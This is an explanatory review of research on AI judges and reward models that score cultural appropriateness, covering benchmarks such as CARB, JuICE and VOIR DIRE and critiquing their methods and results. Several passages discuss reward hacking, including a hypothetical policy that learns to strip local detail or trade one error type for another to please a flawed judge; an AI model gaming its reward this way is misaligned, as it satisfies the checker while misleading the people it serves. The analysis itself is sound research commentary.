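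Some of the surface changes affect the quality of an answer. An answer about "people" is less clear when the question concerns China, and a Spanish answer may be useless to someone who asked in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score can be reasonable in both cases. The results for generative models are also indirect, because the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to an answer's text. This measure correlated at only 0.53 to 0.71 with the verdicts that models gave when prompted.

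Language also affected the scores in another experiment, in which researchers translated answers into ten languages but left the questions unchanged. A reward model based on Qwen scored the translations most consistently when the question was in Chinese, while models based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma were most consistent when it was in English. The researchers suspect that this reflects the languages in each model's original training data.

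The team also trained a policy with a fairly weak generative reward model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reward rose until about step 100 and then fell, both in training and on validation questions, while the policy's answers became more random. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward. But reward hacking normally keeps the training reward rising, and here it fell, so unstable training seems at least as likely an explanation.

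### Training a judge to write its own criteria

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called Think-as-Locals to make generative reward models rely less on surface features. The reward model first writes criteria for the question, gives each a weight and justifies them. It then uses these criteria to pick the better of two answers. The researchers train it with GRPO on pairs that already have a correct label, sampling eight attempts per pair.

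Each attempt earns a reward with two parts. The first is +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The second measures whether the written reasoning made the correct verdict more likely:

R = log P(correct verdict | question, answers, reasoning) − log P(correct verdict | question, answers).

The researchers average this over the tokens, or pieces of text, in the verdict. Suppose the verdict is one token long and the model gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.5 without reasoning. Reasoning that raises the probability to 0.8 earns ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, and reasoning that lowers it to 0.3 earns −0.51.

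Despite the method's name, neither part of the reward tests whether a local person would use the same criteria. In one of the paper's examples, two answers differ on whether dinner guests in China usually arrive on time or slightly late. The untrained model chose "slightly late", and the trained model chose "on time", which the benchmark counts as correct. The trained model's criteria were accuracy (60%), relevance (30%) and completeness (10%). These would suit a question about any country, and a judge using them would still need to know when Chinese guests usually arrive.

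The researchers tested the method in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, and it raised scores on both benchmarks. They also retrained RM-R1, an existing reward model that reasons before giving a verdict, on the same data but without the new method.

| Model and training | CARB before | CARB after | M-RewardBench before | M-RewardBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 7B, retrained on the new data | 54.6 | 75.5 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
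| Qwen2.5 7B, Think-as-Locals | 62.6 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Think-as-Locals | 71.4 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 89.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Think-as-Locals | 58.0 | 66.7 | 75.3 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Think-as-Locals | 42.7 | 49.9 | 66.8 | 74.4 |
| Mistral 7B, Think-as-Locals | 40.1 | 46.6 | 58.5 | 65.8 |

The new data alone raised RM-R1's score on CARB by 20.9 points. Think-as-Locals, with a model of the same size, scored only 3.3 points higher than that, so most of the improvement seems to come from the data.

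That data closely resembles the test. Of the 34,652 training examples, 15,459 are pairs that the researchers set aside while building CARB. They presumably come from similar sources and were made the same way, using matched and mismatched references. A reward model trained on them could learn more about the cultures, but could also learn to recognise answers that a model wrote with the wrong reference. The paper's ablation study removes parts of the reward to see what each contributes, but it removes none of the data, so it can't separate these explanations.

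The results for other model families also raise doubts about how much cultural judgement improved. Gemma, Llama and Mistral gained 6.5 to 8.7 points on CARB and 6.8 to 7.6 points on M-RewardBench, the general benchmark, so they may have become better judges overall. Only the Qwen models improved much more on CARB than on M-RewardBench.

### What a high CARB score measures

Zhang and colleagues had three annotators, all undergraduate or graduate students, check 200 items per culture. Before judging the answers, the students read the source material to learn about the culture, with translations of texts in languages they didn't know. Their agreement was 72% on whether the right answers were culturally appropriate and 81% on whether the wrong answers contained errors. These checks measure how well the answers fit the source material, not which answers people in Thailand or Iraq would prefer.

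Some items test judgement of tone, which can't be checked against a source. One English question asks how to decline a colleague's invitation to an after-work gathering. The answer labelled correct thanks the colleague and ends "I'd love to join another time." One labelled wrong also thanks the colleague and ends "maybe I can join next time." Generative reward models had trouble telling such answers apart. The researchers treat this as a weakness of the models, but the label could equally be at fault, because many English speakers would find either reply perfectly polite.

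This emphasis on documented knowledge is common. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) reviews 20 benchmarks and finds that most treat culture as a set of fixed facts or attitudes that a survey can measure. Anthropologists focus more on how people use and negotiate culture in particular situations. The CARB answer about collectivism in China may agree with a reference work, but it helps little in deciding what to say to a particular Chinese colleague.

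More recent tests suggest that good judgement about stated facts doesn't carry over well to social situations where nobody states the relevant norm. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, tested seven general reward models on scenarios of this kind, in which a person must decide what to do. Each model picked the best of 16 answers. On CultureForest, an existing benchmark, the models' picks scored between 54.45 and 56.23, below the 56.93 for a random pick. The seven included INF-ORM and a Skywork-Reward model based on Gemma 2 27B, both from families that ranked in CARB's top ten. On NormCompass, the researchers' own test, the models' picks scored 3.60 to 3.83 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.60 for a random pick.

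The same study used one of these reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, to train a small policy. The reward model had scored 63% on CARB in the languages of the earlier GRPO experiment, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But the policy's CultureForest score fell from 56.18 to 23.96, while its NormCompass score rose from 3.27 to 3.52. These opposite results are hard to interpret. Another reward method in the comparison caused almost the same fall on CultureForest, so both may have changed something else that lowers the score, such as the form of the answers.

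Yuan and colleagues also trained a specialised reward model with 4 billion parameters. The answers it picked scored 60.23 on CultureForest and 3.92 on NormCompass, better than those picked by any of the seven general models. The training labels came from an automatic evaluator, and the NormCompass answers were graded by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, which was given the relevant norm. The CultureForest result is more independent because that benchmark has its own scoring method, but the gain over a random pick was a modest 3.3 points.

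Newer chatbots have a similar difficulty applying what they know. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) asked ten leading models about 200 cultural sensitivities, first directly and then within a larger task. The models recognised 83.2% of them when asked directly but only 49.9% within a task. GPT-5.4 fell from 84.9% to 64.4%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 from 83.9% to 25.4%. The two kinds of prompt also differed in length and framing, which may account for some of the decline. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI judges.

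### Taste in English and Chinese writing

CARB's wrong answers usually contain something a reader could check. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such clues and leave only differences of taste. Their WritingPreferenceBench contains 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts, including stories, poems, speeches and advertisements. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and the researchers removed any texts with serious grammatical errors, factual errors or clear departures from the instructions. They also excluded pairs that differed greatly in length.

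Eleven experienced evaluators scored the texts from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. Seven native Mandarin speakers scored the Chinese texts, and four native or near-native English speakers scored the English ones. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point, so the remaining pairs should be relatively clear cases.

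The four scalar reward models agreed with the evaluators on 52.7% of pairs on average, and 14 language models prompted as judges agreed on 53.9%. Guessing would give 50%. The three generative reward models that reason before judging averaged about 65% across English and Chinese. One of them, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, while the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. When the paper compares this type of model with the scalar models and prompted judges, it uses 81.8% as the figure for the type.

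Reasoning alone doesn't explain the best model's success. OpenAI's o3, which also reasons before answering, scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese, while ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 68.7% and 62.5% without special reasoning training. In the CARB study, what appears to be the same RM-R1 model scored 54.6% before retraining, compared with 62.6% for the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. RM-R1 was good at recognising writing that trained evaluators liked but relatively poor at recognising correct cultural information, so developers can't assume that a model with one ability also has the other.

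Although the averages were near 50%, not every judge was necessarily guessing. On the 600 Chinese pairs, a judge that guessed would score between 46% and 54% about 95% of the time, but o3 scored 42.0%. Unless the researchers counted unreadable verdicts as errors, o3 seems to have preferred the texts that the evaluators liked less more often than not. Training a model on such a judge could make its writing worse by these evaluators' standards.

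Ying and colleagues emphasise large differences between genres, reporting accuracies from 18.2% to 81.8% across writing categories. Both figures appear among the scores for Chinese poetry, nearly all of which are multiples of one eleventh. This suggests the genre had only about 11 pairs, so a few verdicts can change a score substantially. Two scalar reward models also have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and the same English average, which looks like a copying error and makes the 52.7% average less certain.

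Neither group rated the other's texts, although the study's title refers to preferences "across cultures". The researchers trained all the evaluators on a shared set of standards, and bilingual experts checked that both groups applied them in the same way. This makes the ratings more consistent, but it may also remove some of the cultural differences that matter here. The results show that many judges disagree with trained readers about good writing in both languages. Both groups would need to rate the same texts for researchers to find out whether Chinese and English-speaking readers have different tastes, and which group a judge resembles.

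## Finding cultural errors in long answers

In the tests so far, judges gave one verdict on a whole answer, so the results can't show which mistakes they overlooked. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark from KAIST in South Korea, Google, and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia, asks judges to mark the passages in an answer that contain a cultural or linguistic error, then compares these with the passages that native speakers agreed were wrong.

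Many of the errors are details that seem wrong to a local reader but are not false statements. In one story set in Bangladesh, a model sent the character to a coffee shop, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. A story set in Indonesia described the scent of jasmine as "typically a harbinger of peace". Indonesians associate the scent with funerals and spirits, so the sentence seems eerie to them instead of calm.

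### Thin and thick errors

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished thin from thick description. A thin description of a wink reports only that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains what the wink meant, such as a secret signal to a friend. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz later made thick description a central method for studying culture. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI-generated images. They held workshops with 37 people in Pakistan, Sri Lanka and India, who wrote prompts about their own cultures and discussed the resulting images.

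Participants judged the images in five ways. They noticed incorrect objects, such as a badly drawn Lotus Tower, a Sri Lankan landmark that anyone can check against a photograph. They noticed when something was missing, such as beaches in pictures of Sri Lanka. They objected to details from another culture, such as Arab-style dresses in pictures of Pakistan, and to combinations that made no sense, such as people boating at a Sikh place of worship. They also considered connotations, as when Pakistani participants disliked that every man had a beard because it matched a Western stereotype.

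Some participants knew that an image was wrong but could only say "there's a vibe". Developers can't easily write that kind of knowledge into a judge's rubric. Participants also disagreed about what they wanted to see. In Pakistan, some asked for more modern scenes, while one wanted stray cats and electricity poles. Qadri and colleagues leave open how their approach should change for text. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) makes a more optimistic case for using language models to produce thick description at scale.

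*JuICE* adapts the five categories to text and adds two for language. It calls an error thin if someone can check it against facts or the rules of a language, and thick if recognising it takes a local's sense of what something means, whether it fits or what is missing.

| Category | Kind | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit linguistic error | Thin | Using the Indonesian word for soybeans to mean soy milk |
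| Cultural inaccuracy | Thin | Naming a degree that an Indonesian university doesn't offer |
| Implicit linguistic error | Thick | Encouraging Korean students with the English slang "Nailed It!" |
| Incoherence | Thick | Making traditional snacks in a garden meant for teaching farming |
| Specificity error | Thick | Treating "religious activities" in Indonesia as another term for Islamic study |
| Connotation error | Thick | Presenting the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace |
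| Missingness | Thick | Listing Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism and Confucianism |

The boundary isn't always clear. The Indonesian government recognises six religions, so anyone could check the last example against an official list.

### How people and models built the benchmark

Three language models wrote stories, ideas and practical advice in answers of up to 400 words. The answers about the United States are in English, while those about South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh are in both English and each country's main language. This gives 1,050 answers in seven sets of 150. Another model corrected the grammar so that simple mistakes wouldn't dominate.

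The researchers recruited 44 native annotators who had each spent at least half their lives in the relevant country. For each answer, two annotators and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, independently marked errors and explained their reasons. The researchers then showed each annotator's findings to the other annotator and each model's findings to both annotators. They kept an error only if everyone who checked it agreed. After merging duplicates, they had 7,470 errors, or about seven per answer.

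Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, 39.1% of those Gemini found and 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 found. Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than the annotators, sorted the errors into categories afterwards. On a sample of 191 errors, it agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.56 against 0.59). Both values are moderate, so results for a single category are less certain than the overall scores.

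### What the judges found

*JuICE* uses precision, recall and F1 for the main task rather than Cohen's kappa, because kappa needs a fixed list of items to label, and here each annotator decides how many passages to mark and where they begin and end (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Span Annotators*). A judge gets credit for a passage if the words it shares with an agreed error make up more than 20% of the words in the two combined, counting shared words once. For the nine-word jasmine error, a judge that marks only "harbinger of peace" shares three words (33%) and gets credit, while one that marks only "jasmine" shares one word (11%) and doesn't.

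This rule checks the location of an error but not the judge's reason for marking it. A judge could get credit for the jasmine passage even if it marked the phrase only for being clichéd. When the researchers also had a model compare the reasons, the two methods agreed fairly well, with an average F1 of 0.79.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
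| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, found just over half of the agreed errors, but slightly more than half of the passages it marked were not agreed errors. Claude Opus 4.7 marked fewer passages and a larger share of them were correct, but it missed almost two-thirds of the agreed errors.

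The six best judges were better at finding thin errors than thick ones. Their recall ranged from 0.38 to 0.69 for cultural inaccuracies and from 0.36 to 0.72 for explicit linguistic errors, which are both thin. For thick errors, it was 0.25 to 0.55 for connotation, 0.28 to 0.47 for specificity and 0.19 to 0.31 for missing context. In a further comparison of 14 models, including much weaker ones, the average gap between thin and thick errors was small, at 3 to 10 percentage points depending on the country and language. The stronger models are more useful as judges, but much of their advantage comes from catching thin errors.

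The low score for missing context may be partly due to the task. An omission has no obvious place in the text, but annotators had to mark a passage for it. In a story about football fans in a Seoul sports bar, annotators marked only the word "soda", because a local would expect beer. A judge that identified the missing beer but marked the description of the bar would get no credit.

In a second test, the judges decide whether a given sentence contains an error, so they don't have to mark its exact boundaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro again did best, with an F1 of 0.57. Missing context again had the lowest recall of any category, at 0.10 to 0.31. Claude Opus 4.7 classified 85% of sentences correctly but found only 24% of those with errors. Its accuracy looks high only because about 82% of sentences contain no error, a figure implied by the published scores.

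The average F1 was lowest for answers about the United States (0.21) and highest for answers in Bengali (0.42), although models usually know more about American life. The researchers warn against reading these scores as a measure of cultural knowledge. The Bengali answers contained many mistakes in the language itself, which are easier to find, while almost 70% of the errors that people found in the American answers were thick. Models built for Korea or Southeast Asia didn't outperform the strongest general models on answers from their own region.

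Judges can look much better when the errors come from a different source. For *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find cultural errors. On a balanced test, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, it was about 80% accurate at detecting whether an error was present, and it did better than GPT-5. Some of the errors were wrong options from existing quizzes, and another model planted the rest, which human checkers confirmed were real errors. But a model can plant only errors it can come up with, and these are probably easier for other models to find than the ones models make by accident. Leiter and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic errors may not match those in real text.

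### Fact-checking the same answers

Earlier cultural benchmarks often checked answers against written knowledge, and *JuICE* tested two such methods. The first, norm entailment, checks whether an answer supports a documented custom. *JuICE* applied it to 210 answers to questions from CultureBank, a collection of norms gathered from online communities. The 98 answers that passed still averaged 6.08 agreed errors, compared with 8.63 for the 112 that failed.

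One answer about Korean desserts said that modern bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. The claim passed because it fitted a documented norm that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet, but that norm was too general to show whether bakeries use black garlic in these desserts. Korean annotators marked the claim as an error because they didn't recognise black garlic as an ingredient in such desserts.

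The second method, claim verification, breaks a text into factual claims and looks for evidence for each. If a character in Bangladesh goes downstairs to a breakfast of paratha and lentil soup, the claims include that paratha is a common breakfast there and that multi-storey houses are common. The researchers extracted 15,134 claims and treated unsupported ones as errors. With Wikipedia as the evidence, the method reached an F1 of 0.20. Wikipedia did not support 11,052 of the claims, often because it had no relevant entry. With Google Search, only 2,958 claims lacked support, but F1 fell to 0.12 because the method missed 91% of the errors.

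In 2,122 sentences, search results supported a claim where annotators had found an error. A search can confirm a definition without detecting that the answer misuses it. For example, one answer correctly described han as a Korean concept of collective grief but used it to explain how Koreans mourn at funerals. Annotators objected that han is a much broader historical feeling.

The comparison with LLM judges is somewhat unfair to claim verification, because the benchmark also includes spelling mistakes and awkward tone, which checking cultural facts can't find. Still, the han and black garlic examples show that better evidence wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the error can be in how an answer uses a fact.

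### How far the scores are from human performance

A person wouldn't get a perfect F1 of 1 on this task, so the score of 0.51 is best compared with how often two native speakers independently marked the same passage. *JuICE* doesn't report this. Its appendix reports how often annotators accepted an error that another annotator had already found, which ranged from 64% for American answers to 87% for Bengali ones. Accepting an error is much easier than finding it, so these figures can't serve as a human benchmark for the task.

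By a rough calculation, the best AI judges had a higher F1 score than a typical native speaker would. Human annotators marked an average of 2.26 errors per answer, and the other annotator accepted about 76% of them, leaving 1.7. The final set has 7.1 errors per answer, so a typical annotator would have a precision of 0.76 but a recall of only 0.24, which gives an F1 of about 0.37. If the average of 2.26 covers both annotators rather than one, that score would be even lower.

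That doesn't mean models are better judges of culture. The final set contains many errors that people confirmed only after a model had pointed them out, and some may be too minor for a reader to notice. In every country and language, annotators accepted a larger share of the errors proposed by models (84% to 93%) than of those proposed by each other. Models may have proposed errors that were more clear-cut, but their suggestions may also have influenced the annotators. In a translation experiment described in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), AI assistance raised the number of errors people marked from 0.5 to 1.6 per segment.

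To reduce the influence of the models, *JuICE* also scored judges only on errors that people had found themselves. Gemini 3 Flash had the best recall, at 0.48. But this subset contains only errors that at least one of the two annotators found, so their average recall had to be at least 0.50. Their own findings set the standard, so they would have this advantage even if they were no better than the judge at finding errors.

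F1 on this subset is even harder to interpret because it counts a valid error as a false alarm if only a model had proposed it. No judge scored above 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall of 0.46 and F1 of 0.25 imply a precision of about 0.17, compared with 0.46 on the full set, even though it marked the same passages in both cases. The scores also imply that people found roughly 3,300 of the 7,470 errors, so a judge that marked all 7,470 and nothing else would have a precision of about 0.44 and an F1 of only 0.61 on the subset.

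Almaghout and colleagues studied a different task, finding errors in translations. Two human annotators agreed on the location of errors with an F1 of 0.51, while four language models agreed with people at 0.39 to 0.44. The study counted any overlap between two marked passages as agreement, a more lenient rule than the one in *JuICE*. When annotators also had to name the same type of error, human agreement was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.07 for wording inappropriate to the context and zero for register (the level of formality). People may disagree just as much about where a story has the wrong connotation. Kasner and colleagues also found only moderate agreement between models and people, although the models made errors at about the same rate as skilled crowdworkers.

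Requiring everyone to agree removes careless marks, but it also removes errors that one native speaker sees and another reasonably doesn't. More than a third of the errors that people marked in American answers were removed this way. A judge that finds one of the removed errors gets no credit and loses precision. Thick errors are probably more likely to be removed because they depend more on interpretation, though the study doesn't report acceptance rates by category.

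The annotators don't represent their countries. The researchers recruited them mainly through universities and an online platform for research participants. Eight of the ten Koreans were under 25 and nine were women, while 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. In Qadri and colleagues' workshops, participants from one part of Pakistan had never heard of a holiday that others celebrated for ten days. Two students from the same city could easily both mark a rural custom as an error.

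In a fairer comparison, a third native speaker would look for errors in the same answers without seeing the models' suggestions or the other annotators' marks. Researchers could then score that person and the judges against the same set of errors. Until then, they can use the scores to see which kinds of error a judge tends to miss, but not to measure how far it falls short of a person.

### Telling a judge what to look for

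A judge may miss thick errors because nobody asked it to look for them. The researchers gave Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, a definition and example paragraphs for each error category. Recall rose by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 points for thin ones, but precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52. F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44, less than the usual difference between runs with different prompts. The researchers report a statistically significant gain in only one category, incoherence.

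When the researchers gave the judge examples of only thin errors, its recall fell in four of the five thick categories. A developer who uses only factual mistakes as examples in a judge's instructions, because they are the easiest to collect, could therefore make the judge worse at noticing other kinds of error.

In single runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, the definitions and examples raised recall for thick cultural errors by an average of 12.2 and 10.4 points respectively. Precision fell by about four points, and F1 dropped slightly for both. Better prompts can evidently bring out some knowledge that judges don't use by default. Some of the extra marks that counted against precision may flag real errors, because the benchmark may not list every error. If the judge were used in training, any wrong marks would penalise good writing.

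### What training would leave behind

*JuICE* tested judges but didn't use them to train a model. A hypothetical example shows how the errors they miss could affect training. A user asks for a story set in Java. The first answer names a degree that the local university doesn't offer, but uses jasmine to suggest that a spirit is near. The second has its facts right, but uses jasmine to create a peaceful mood and treats a sacred object as a souvenir. An Indonesian rater may well prefer the first. A judge that detects only factual errors would choose the second. Training on that choice would teach the policy to use jasmine with the wrong meaning.

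Suppose a policy trained with GRPO writes eight stories. Half contain a factual error and half use jasmine wrongly, with two stories for each combination. The judge gives 1 to the four stories without a factual error and 0 to the other four, so training makes the first four more likely and the others less likely. Two stories in each set of four use jasmine wrongly, so the effects on that error cancel out. Eventually the factual errors disappear, every story scores 1 and the policy stops changing, although half of its stories still use jasmine wrongly.

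Real judges do find some connotation errors, so training would discourage these somewhat too. But suppose a judge finds 60% of factual errors and 25% of connotation errors, and subtracts one point for each error it finds. One factual error lowers the policy's score by 0.60 points on average, and two connotation errors lower it by 0.50. The policy can then raise its average score by removing one factual error, even if it adds two wrong connotations.

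A model could avoid factual errors by leaving out local detail. A story that names no food, holiday or place gives an AI judge few facts to check. Local readers may find the story empty, but missing context is the kind of error that the judges in *JuICE* were least likely to notice.

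## One judge measured against American and Chinese raters

*JuICE* kept an error only if everyone who checked it agreed, so each country had a single standard for the judge to meet. A judge used in several countries may have to score the same thing for people who disagree about it. Lee and colleagues built the VOIR DIRE benchmark for this situation. Five American and five mainland Chinese raters scored the same 626 images, and so did six multimodal models, which accept images as well as text.

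The images come in matched pairs, one with an American subject and one with a Chinese subject, such as a celebratory meal in each country. Both images in a pair carry the same question, which is answered with a score from 1 to 5. Nearly half the images show food and drink, and the rest show clothing and people or architecture and symbols. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image generated them all, using the same lighting and composition settings within each pair so that the cultural content would be the main difference.

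### Two consistent groups that disagree

The five American and five Chinese raters serve as separate reference pools. Raters within each pool largely agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the two pools' ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average, or 2.89 points for Chinese food.

Both pools of raters could generally tell the American images from the Chinese ones, so ignorance doesn't explain the disagreement. On a scale from −2 (Chinese) to +2 (American), American raters gave the American images an average of +1.61 and the Chinese images −1.51. Chinese raters gave them +1.70 and −1.68. Both pools also considered nearly nine in ten of the questions subjective.

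The correlation is negative overall because each pool of raters scored images from its own country higher. On average, American raters scored American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese images, and Chinese raters scored Chinese images 0.85 points higher than American images. Within each category from one country, such as Chinese food, the two pools' ratings had a weak positive correlation, between 0.04 and 0.39.

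This difference also raises the American alpha. If five raters agreed only on scoring American images 2.2 points higher and otherwise scored at random, with scores spread evenly over the scale, their alpha would be about 0.6. By the same rough calculation, an overall alpha of 0.86 corresponds to about 0.65 among images from one country. The Americans may therefore have agreed less about individual Chinese dishes than the overall alpha suggests.

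### What an average conceals

Suppose the American raters give an image 2, the Chinese raters give it 4 and a judge gives it 3. The judge's error is 0 against the average of all ten people and 1 against each pool. A second judge gives the image 4, as the Chinese raters do, and has an error of 1 against the average. A developer who checks judges against the average would choose the first judge, even though it agrees with neither pool.

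Averaging can also erase the training signal. If American raters score two answers 5 and 1, and Chinese raters score them 1 and 5, both answers average 3. A reward model trained on the averages would learn to score the answers equally, even though every rater strongly preferred one of them.

For these reasons, Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each pool separately. The table gives the average distance between the two pools, the judges' average error against each pool, and the lowest error any of the six judges reached with any of ten prompts.

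| Images | Distance between the pools | Average error against Americans | Average error against Chinese raters | Lowest error against Americans | Lowest error against Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 1.38 | 0.87 | 1.10 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Chinese | 2.16 | 1.83 | 0.94 | 1.26 | 0.68 |

Some of this error is unavoidable because the two pools of raters disagree. For any image, the judge's distance from the Americans plus its distance from the Chinese raters must at least equal the distance between the two pools. On the Chinese images, that minimum averages 2.16, so no single set of scores could bring both average errors below 1.08. The judges' two errors add up to 2.77, so most of the total comes from the disagreement between the pools. How the error is split depends on the judge, and these judges were about twice as far from the Americans as from the Chinese raters.

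### Judges that rarely give low scores

Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to two failures. The first is poor calibration, in which the judges use the scale differently from people. Only 6% to 16% of a judge's scores were 1 or 2, depending on the model. The American pool gave 213 of the images, about a third, a consensus score of 2 or lower. The judges gave those images a 1 or 2 10.0% to 23.8% of the time.

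The judges also scored the two sets of images almost the same, averaging 3.84 for the Chinese images and about 4.00 for the American ones. As with the compressed norm estimates for 90 societies, real differences between groups of people almost disappear in the model's numbers. A judge that gives nearly everything a 4 would also produce many tied scores, which give GRPO no training signal.

The second failure is one of orientation. Even a judge that used the whole scale might follow one pool's taste more than the other's. To measure this, the study uses a tilt score T, which is −1 if the judge gives the Chinese pool's score and +1 if it gives the American pool's. If u is the American score, c the Chinese score and m the judge's, then placing the judge on a straight line between the pools gives

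T = (2m − u − c) / (u − c).

On the Chinese images, T averaged −0.35. It rose to −0.20 when the prompt told the judges to answer as Americans, so they still leaned towards the Chinese raters. Lee and colleagues conclude that a lean remains after the calibration problem is partly corrected.

T can't separate the two failures, however. Suppose Americans give an image 1 and Chinese raters give it 4. A judge that has no cultural preference but never scores below 3 might give it a 3, for a T of (6 − 5)/(1 − 4), or −0.33, close to the average the study found. This floor mostly remained when judges were told to answer as Americans. Even with the most effective American prompt, the judges gave a 1 or 2 to only 22% to 27% of the images that Americans had scored that low. The remaining lean could therefore come largely from the floor.

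Correlations are better evidence of a separate lean, because they don't change when all of a judge's scores are raised or compressed. All six judges' scores correlated more strongly with the Chinese ratings than with the American ones. But a hard floor can affect correlations too. A judge that turns every 1 and 2 into a 3 loses the distinctions at the bottom of the scale, where the American pool had many scores. A cleaner test would use the 39 images that both pools scored 2 or lower, because a high score there can't reflect either pool's taste. The study doesn't report the judges' results for these images separately.

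### Why the lean is towards the Chinese raters

The judges seem to be closer to whichever group gives higher scores, because they give mostly 3s, 4s and 5s themselves. Each group scored images from its own culture more generously than the other group did. The judges were slightly closer to the Americans on American images and much closer to the Chinese raters on Chinese images. The difference was largest for Chinese food, where the judges' error was 1.29 points higher against Americans than against Chinese raters. For Chinese architecture, it was only 0.21 points higher.

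Lee and colleagues attribute the direction of the judges' lean to how they selected the images. Both pools rated 227 images 4 or higher and 39 images 2 or lower. The remaining 360 are contested, and the Chinese pool rated most of them higher than the American pool did. The same judges could lean the other way on a benchmark with more images that Americans like and Chinese people dislike, so the result isn't evidence that AI judges generally favour Chinese taste.

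The selection also makes disagreement look more common than it probably is. About 58% of the final images are contested, but three bicultural experts wrote questions that they expected people in the two countries to answer differently, and the researchers dropped those that did not divide the two groups. One discarded image, of a cup of instant noodles, was scored moderately high by both.

Datasets not designed around cultural disagreement contain less of it. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) divided countries into four groups by their answers to the World Values Survey, then counted the items that a majority in exactly one group would probably consider unsafe. These made up about 10% of the items in most of the datasets they examined. VOIR DIRE uses a broader definition, so the percentages aren't directly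 comparable, but a judge in ordinary use would probably face far fewer contested items than it would in VOIR DIRE.

### Telling the judge who to be

The simplest fix is a persona prompt, an instruction to the judge to answer as a member of a named group. The study's basic version specified the perspective of a typical American or Chinese person. A more detailed version closely followed the criteria for recruiting the raters. The American one, for example, described someone aged 24 to 30 who regularly uses Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. Both versions came in English and Chinese.

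The personas helped somewhat. When the persona matched the country shown in the image, the judges' error against that country's raters was 0.81 points, compared with 1.09 when it didn't match. The extra detail and the language of the prompt made almost no difference.

American scores for Chinese images were the hardest to predict. Five of the six judges stayed closer to the Chinese raters under every persona. Only Llama 4 Scout moved past the midpoint, to a T of +0.13. On the Chinese food that Americans liked least, even the most effective American persona left the scores more than a point too high. The lowest error for any judge and prompt was 1.26 points, from Claude Opus 4.7 with an American persona written in Chinese. Because the researchers picked this combination after seeing the results, a developer who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

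### Showing the judge some ratings

A developer could instead show the judge how people in the target pool score images. Lee and colleagues put five rated images in the prompt, one for each score from 1 to 5, so the judge could see that people use low scores. They tested all four combinations of American or Chinese raters with American or Chinese images.

The examples led the judges to give higher scores. On the Chinese images, the share of 1s and 2s stayed the same or fell slightly, from 12.7% to as little as 10.9%, while the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. T moved from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. The average error against the American pool grew by 0.04 to 0.09 points, and the error against the Chinese pool shrank by about as much.

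Whether the examples had been scored by American or Chinese raters changed T by at most 0.04. This difference hardly mattered, so even examples scored by Americans moved the judges away from the American pool. Examples also undid about half or more of the American persona's effect, shifting T from −0.20 to between −0.30 and −0.37, and Llama 4 Scout no longer passed the midpoint.

These changes are small. The study reports extremely low p-values from 18,780 scores per comparison, but those scores come from the same six models repeatedly rating 313 images, so the tests overstate the amount of independent evidence. Five examples also can't establish that the remaining asymmetry is "unremovable", as Lee and colleagues call it. One image for each score gives a judge little chance to learn what Americans dislike about Chinese food, and the study didn't test longer sets of examples or training on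 the ratings.

### Where the developer is based

Three of the judges came from American companies (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese ones (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). On the Chinese images, both groups were closer to the Chinese raters. The American models had an error of 1.00 against the Chinese raters and 1.74 against the American raters, and the Chinese models had errors of 0.88 and 1.92. If each group simply had better information about its own country, the American models would have been closer to the American raters.

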